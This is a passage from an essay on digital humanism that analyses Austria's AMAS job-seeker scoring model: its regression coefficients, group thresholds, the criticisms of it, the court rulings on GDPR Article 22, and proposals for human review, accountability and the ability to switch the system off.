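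A requirement that a person make the original decision is harder to justify. One reason for the requirement is accuracy, but this doesn't apply where software makes fewer mistakes and a person has no relevant knowledge that it lacks. Another is that somebody must be answerable. This reason assumes that machines cannot be responsible, because otherwise the machine could answer for the refusal itself. But even if machines cannot be responsible, the bank's managers could answer for a refusal that no person had made, as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. Digital humanists therefore also have to show that Anna is owed a decision by a responsible agent, and not just an answer from one afterwards.

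Lawyers often give a different reason, human dignity. Data Protection Hub's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains the provision as protection against becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". One could defend this view without denying that machines can be responsible. A defendant may want a jury of fellow citizens even if a professional judge would be just as responsible and more often right. Similarly, people might reasonably insist that other people decide whether to imprison them or take away their children. Their claim to a human decision is less obvious when they apply for a phone contract at 10 euros a month, and the European exceptions for contracts and consent suggest that legislators saw no such claim there.

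## What the principle requires of a real system: scoring job seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), helps people find work and pays for courses and wage subsidies. A decision about an unemployed person's retraining course matters more than one about a phone contract and less than one about a prison sentence. From 2016 the AMS developed a system called AMAS to predict each job seeker's chances of finding work, and it planned to require its caseworkers to use it from 1 January 2021. The data protection authority stopped the plan. AMAS is a good case for working out what digital humanism demands in practice because the model's builders had published how it worked, and the courts then argued for five years about who would really be making the decisions.

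### Why AMS wanted a score

Bachberger-Strolz, in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, traces the idea to about 2015, when unemployment was rising and the budget for getting people back to work was not keeping up. AMS wanted to concentrate its support on people with medium chances of finding a job. It reasoned that people with good chances would find one anyway, while even an expensive course might not be enough for people with poor chances. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, AMS also wanted caseworkers to assess each person as accurately and quickly as possible so that they could handle more cases.

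Employment offices were already making forecasts of this kind before AMAS. The 2020 Wiener Zeitung essay *Jedem Arbeitslosen das Seine?* points out that they had long reserved programmes for groups such as older people or the long-term unemployed. Each of these rules implies a forecast about who will struggle to find work, and AMAS turned that forecast into a number. Without AMAS, job seekers still face predictions, but these are rougher and made partly in the caseworker's head.

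### How the model calculates a chance

In *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe the model that their research firm, Synthesis Forschung, built for AMS. The model uses a person's sex, age group, citizenship, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, type of occupation, local labour market, and record of work and unemployment over the previous four years. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023) noted that it leaves out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

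The builders and AMS had to agree on what counts as success. They chose two targets:

- Short-term: at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.
- Long-term: at least 180 days of such work within two years.

To predict who will reach a target, the builders used a method called logistic regression on the records of people who had registered as unemployed in earlier years. The method gives each trait a number, called a coefficient, so that the predictions fit those records as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the program adds the coefficients that apply to her to a starting value. A formula then turns the total, z, into a probability p between 0 and 1:

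p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The published equation for the short-term target starts at 0.10, which corresponds to a 52 per cent chance. This is the result for a healthy Austrian man under 30 who left school without further qualifications, works in services and lives in a district with a favourable labour market. He has had a job for at least three quarters of the past four years and has not been registered as unemployed in that time.

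Two invented job seekers, Paul and Lena, illustrate how a single trait can affect a score. Both are 35 and Austrian, have completed an apprenticeship, work in services and live in the same district. Both have had a job for most of the past four years, with one short period of unemployment and no AMS course.

| | Paul | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Female | – | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
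| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Type of district | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Unemployed in one of the past four years | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Total (z) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Chance of reaching the short-term target | 67.3% | 64.1% |

The difference is only about three percentage points, but AMS set the threshold for its high group at 66 per cent, so Paul is above it and Lena is below. Age has a larger effect. If Paul were 50, the model would subtract 0.70 instead of 0.13, and his chance would fall to 53.7 per cent.

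Some coefficients are surprising. If Paul had been unemployed at some point in at least three of the past four years, he would get 1.98 points instead of 0.65, and his chance would rise to 89 per cent. This probably reflects seasonal workers in tourism and construction, who lose their jobs every year and soon find new ones. The model also counts care responsibilities only for women, so Lena would lose another 0.15 points if she had small children to look after.

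Real scores could differ somewhat from these. A more detailed version of the model has 371 terms, many of them for combinations of traits such as sex and age.

### From the score to the support

AMS combined the two targets to sort job seekers into three groups. The shares in the table are for about 440,000 cases with complete records, at the start of unemployment. The high and low shares come from Holl and colleagues, and the medium share is the remainder. The description of the support comes mainly from the trade publication PPC Land's report on the latest court ruling.

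| Group | Condition | Share of cases | Planned support |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | More than 66% chance of reaching the short-term target | 32% | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Everyone else | 64% | Intensive support from the full range of services |
| Low | Less than 25% chance of reaching the long-term target | 4% | 90 to 95% of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Lena would almost certainly be in the medium group, although we cannot calculate this exactly because the published coefficients cover only the short-term target. She would have better access to a course than Paul, so the deduction for being a woman helps her. For a woman near the lower threshold, a similar deduction could mean losing the chance of expensive training. Whether a low score helps or harms somebody therefore depends on where AMS sets its thresholds and what it offers each group.

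AMS intended to keep supporting the low group. In a text for its clients, it explained that outside providers would give these people more intensive individual support, including at a new kind of advice centre. This would leave AMS's own staff more time for the medium group and for finding people jobs.

Among cases with complete records, 45 per cent were in the low group after a year of unemployment and 65 per cent after two years. At the start, 39 per cent of men were in the high group, compared with 21 per cent of women.

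Holl and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the predictions for the low group and 80 per cent of those for the high group were correct. These high rates mostly follow from how they defined the groups. If everyone in the low group really has less than a 25 per cent chance of reaching the target, predicting failure for all of them will be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Even so, 15 per cent of the low group, about 2,600 of the 17,600 cases, found more work than predicted.

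### A forecast of need or of benefit

The model predicts who will find work, not how much a course would improve their chances, so even with an accurate score AMS would not know whom a course would help most. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of finding work from 20 to 35 per cent, and another's from 50 to 55 per cent. AMS would achieve three times as much by giving the place to the first person, who has the lower score.

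In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO) examined whether the scores were suitable for targeting support. They did the study for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, both of which represent employees. WIFO's *Algorithmic Profiling* reports no systematic evidence that programmes help people with low predicted chances less than people with medium ones. Moving resources from the low group to the medium group, as AMS had proposed, would therefore not have brought the expected gains in efficiency. This is the strongest objection to AMAS, and it would apply equally if caseworkers had sorted everyone by hand.

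In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues had already questioned the system's claim to objectivity. They studied its technical documentation and AMS's policy documents and argued that social values and political goals, as well as technical considerations, had shaped its design. The article's subtitle describes the system as a way to make austerity effective. The team also wrote a 120-page study in German. According to a summary by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), that study found far-reaching consequences for job seekers, AMS staff and AMS itself.

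The deduction of 0.14 for women illustrates their point. If employers discriminate against women, the deduction may be accurate as a forecast, but it doesn't follow that women should get less help. AMS has to decide whether a disadvantage is a reason to spend more or less on someone, and data can't settle that. However, the article is mainly an analysis of documents, so it is better evidence about the choices built into the system than about how caseworkers would have used it.

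### The defence that caseworkers decide

AMS answered most criticism by saying that its caseworkers had the final say. In training slides for its staff, AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion". Caseworkers would discuss it with the job seeker, consider what the model had left out, and choose the group themselves. As described, this is the decision support that the Vienna Manifesto calls for.

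The same slides list exceptions to caseworkers' wide freedom to decide a job seeker's group. Caseworkers had no say when an AMS rule determined the group, as it did for young people and for anyone who already had a promise of a job. They could also lose their say if a "perspective check" produced a different result.

On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from January 2021 unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that the score created new information about people, so a law had to mention this kind of processing explicitly. It also argued that AMAS violated Article 22 of the GDPR because the caseworkers' final say rested on internal guidelines that did not bind AMS and that nobody outside could enforce. The authority also thought that some caseworkers might simply adopt the score because they had little time for each conversation.

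In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the order. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions without any human involvement, and that the guidelines clearly left the decision to the caseworkers. It treated whether the caseworkers would follow the guidelines as a separate question.

Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set this ruling aside. It accepted that the law allowed AMS to use the data to estimate people's chances, so it rejected part of the authority's case. But the EU's highest court had just decided in the SCHUFA case that a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The Austrian judges concluded that this can be true even when a caseworker has the final say. Training and guidelines might show that the score was not the only factor, but it could still be the decisive one. The lower court had not established what else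 caseworkers considered or how much weight they gave it, so it had to hear the case again.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of AMS. According to PPC Land, it found that caseworkers always spoke to the job seeker first and had to depart from the score if their own assessment differed. The program could not reverse their corrections. Caseworkers could read an explanation of each result and ask a specialist in their office to check it. AMS also monitored how often they changed the scores, so it could intervene if some of them accepted every result. The court saw no sign that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive despite these safeguards.

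These are much better safeguards than a signature at the bottom of a list. But AMAS never became compulsory nationwide, so the court was mainly judging a plan. The Polish caseworkers described earlier had the same freedom and hardly ever used it. Figures on what Austrian caseworkers did under normal time pressure would be needed to know whether they would have done better.

The ruling also came too late for AMS. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in the autumn of 2020 and lost almost all of the roughly 2.5 million euros it had invested. He said AMS would not revive AMAS and that one would probably use AI today instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) takes the decision to support the system's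 continued use, although AMS had already deleted it. It also notes that the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), does not list one among its main cases, but the authority may still have filed one.

### Deciding what to delegate

An organisation that takes digital humanism seriously has to decide which choices software may make before it builds anything. AMAS could estimate a job seeker's chance of finding work, assign her to a group, or determine whether she got a particular course. Software is good at estimating chances from thousands of earlier cases, but the decision to refuse someone a course should depend on facts the model does not have, such as whether she wants to change her occupation.

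AMS could ration courses without violating the ban on offsetting one person's basic rights against gains to others. Nobody has a basic right to a particular course, and AMS cannot pay for all of them. A system that decided who received enough money to live on would be much harder to justify.

The decision to delegate also needs a legal basis and evidence. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found nothing in the AMS statute that would permit the score to be decisive, so AMS would probably have needed new legislation to make it so. AMS should also have tested its assumption about the medium group before spending 2.5 million euros. It could have allocated places on some oversubscribed courses by lottery among people from the low and medium groups, then measured in each group how much more likely participants were to find work than those who missed out, and compared the results.

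### Naming who answers

"AMS is responsible" is too vague, because different people made the choices that together determined Paul's and Lena's support. For AMAS, a list of them might have looked like this:

| Choice | What somebody has to justify | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Giving most support to people with medium chances | The AMS leadership |
| Model | Counting care responsibilities only for women | Synthesis Forschung for proposing it, AMS for accepting it |
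| Threshold | Drawing the lines at 66 and 25 per cent | The managers who approved them |
| Individual case | Leaving Paul in the high group | His caseworker, if she could have changed it |

The same model would have put both applicants in the high group if AMS had set the threshold at 64 per cent, and neither if it had set it at 68. Holl and colleagues write that AMS took account of how many predictions turned out to be correct when it set the thresholds. That is a sensible statistical criterion, but it doesn't justify giving more help to somebody with a 64 per cent chance than to somebody with a 67 per cent chance.

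The definition of success is part of the goal, and someone must be responsible for it too. A trained carpenter who spends 90 days packing boxes in a warehouse counts as a success. If caseworkers and managers start working towards that target, they may push people into the first available job.

### Reasons, time and a record of disagreement

AMAS gave caseworkers reasons they could check, at least in part. A caseworker could see that the model had recorded an impairment to Lena's health and ask her whether that was still true. She could also notice that the model had only three levels of education, so it treated someone who had just finished secondary school like an engineer with a degree. These explanations were possible because the model was simple enough to calculate by hand. If AMS replaced it with the kind of AI that Kopf mentioned, a caseworker might get a fluent explanation but have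 no way to check whether it was true.

Time is the weak point of the design. AMS wanted caseworkers to handle more cases and also to question the score, which is possible only if the score saves more time than checking it takes. AMS could at least ask caseworkers for one sentence of reasons whether they agree or disagree with the score, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

AMS planned to count the changes that caseworkers made. A more useful record would also include the direction of each change, the reason for it, the job seeker's sex and age, and what happened afterwards. Suppose caseworkers moved 1,000 people out of the low group and 40 per cent of them reached the two-year target, compared with 15 per cent of those who stayed. This would suggest that the caseworkers knew something that the model's scores did not reflect. Some of the difference could come from the additional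 support, so AMS would still need the kind of test with planted errors described earlier.

### Reaching a person

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld show why human contact matters with the example of an insurance contract that nobody had agreed to and that no person could stop. This could happen if the insurer's website let customers renew, change or cancel a contract but had no option for people who never had one. Someone who wrote to say that there never was a contract would get an automatic reply with the cancellation deadline, then a reminder to pay. Each step may work as its programmers intended. An employee would quickly understand that the complaint didn't fit any of the options, and she could delete the contract if the company had given her the authority.

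Paul could have a similar problem if he were bringing up two children alone. If the model made the same deduction for fathers as for mothers, his chance would be 63.9 per cent, and he would be in the medium group with Lena. Instead, he is in the high group, which gets less support on the assumption that its members need less. He cannot solve this by correcting his data, because they are already correct and there is no field where he can explain his situation. He needs to tell someone who can change his group.

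In this respect AMS's plan was fairly good. Every job seeker would talk to a caseworker, who had to record any disagreement about their chances, and every office had an ombudsperson for complaints. But Paul's caseworker could only correct his result, not make the model count care responsibilities for other fathers. An ombudsperson in a local office presumably could not change the model either. Complaints about the model have to reach the people who are responsible for it. Otherwise, each father has to discover the problem and argue his case separately, and less confident fathers will get less support.

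The data protection authority's objection to internal guidelines also applies to the right to contest the score. If AMS can change its guidelines whenever it likes, and job seekers cannot rely on them in court, they can contest a score only as long as AMS allows it. Legislators could make this right legally enforceable.

### Being able to stop

People remain in control of a system only if they can still do without it. Because AMAS had not yet become compulsory in 2020, caseworkers could carry on as before when the authority prohibited it. After ten years of use this would have been harder, because AMS might have hired fewer caseworkers and new ones might never have learned to assess job seekers without a score. An organisation can prevent this by having its staff handle some cases without the system and by naming in advance who can switch it off and for what reasons.

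The end of AMAS also shows that withdrawing a system can destroy evidence. After the deletion, nobody could use the pilot data to find out whether caseworkers had corrected the right scores. A better procedure would stop the system immediately but let an independent body keep the records, under strict conditions, until it has examined them.

### What it costs

Human involvement takes a lot of staff time. AMS deals with about 1.2 million cases a year, so spending five more minutes checking each score would take caseworkers 100,000 hours, or about 60 full-time jobs. AMS could instead review only the people at risk of losing access to expensive training. Half an hour for each of the 17,600 cases in the low group would take 8,800 hours, or between five and six full-time jobs. But this would miss Paul, whose score is too high, so he would still need a way to ask for a review.

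Contesting a result also takes time. If a course begins on Monday and the review takes three weeks, AMS must either hold a place that somebody else could have used or make the applicant wait for the next course. Short review deadlines and a few reserve places would help, but both cost money.

Human judgement can also be extremely inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who applied for asylum at the immigration court in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. AMAS sorted people by 81,000 possible combinations of traits and gave everyone with the same combination the same score. Caseworkers who are free to correct the scores will treat some of these people differently, sometimes for a good reason, as with Paul, and sometimes only because one caseworker is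 stricter than another.

A caseworker is not necessarily fairer than the model, either. One who believes that mothers do not want to work may do more damage than a deduction of 0.15 points, and her prejudice is harder to detect. The deduction affects every mother in the country, but it appears in a published table, so the public can demand that AMS remove it. AMS would therefore have to check caseworkers' corrections for bias as carefully as the scores, and perhaps have a second caseworker decide disputed cases, which would make the procedure even slower and more expensive.

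The extra time this takes caseworkers is easier to justify for some decisions than for others. If AMS wrongly refuses someone a two-day workshop on job applications, a caseworker can correct the mistake at the next appointment. But an applicant wrongly refused a three-year nursing course may spend the rest of her working life in jobs she would otherwise have left, so preventing that mistake is well worth half an hour of a caseworker's time.
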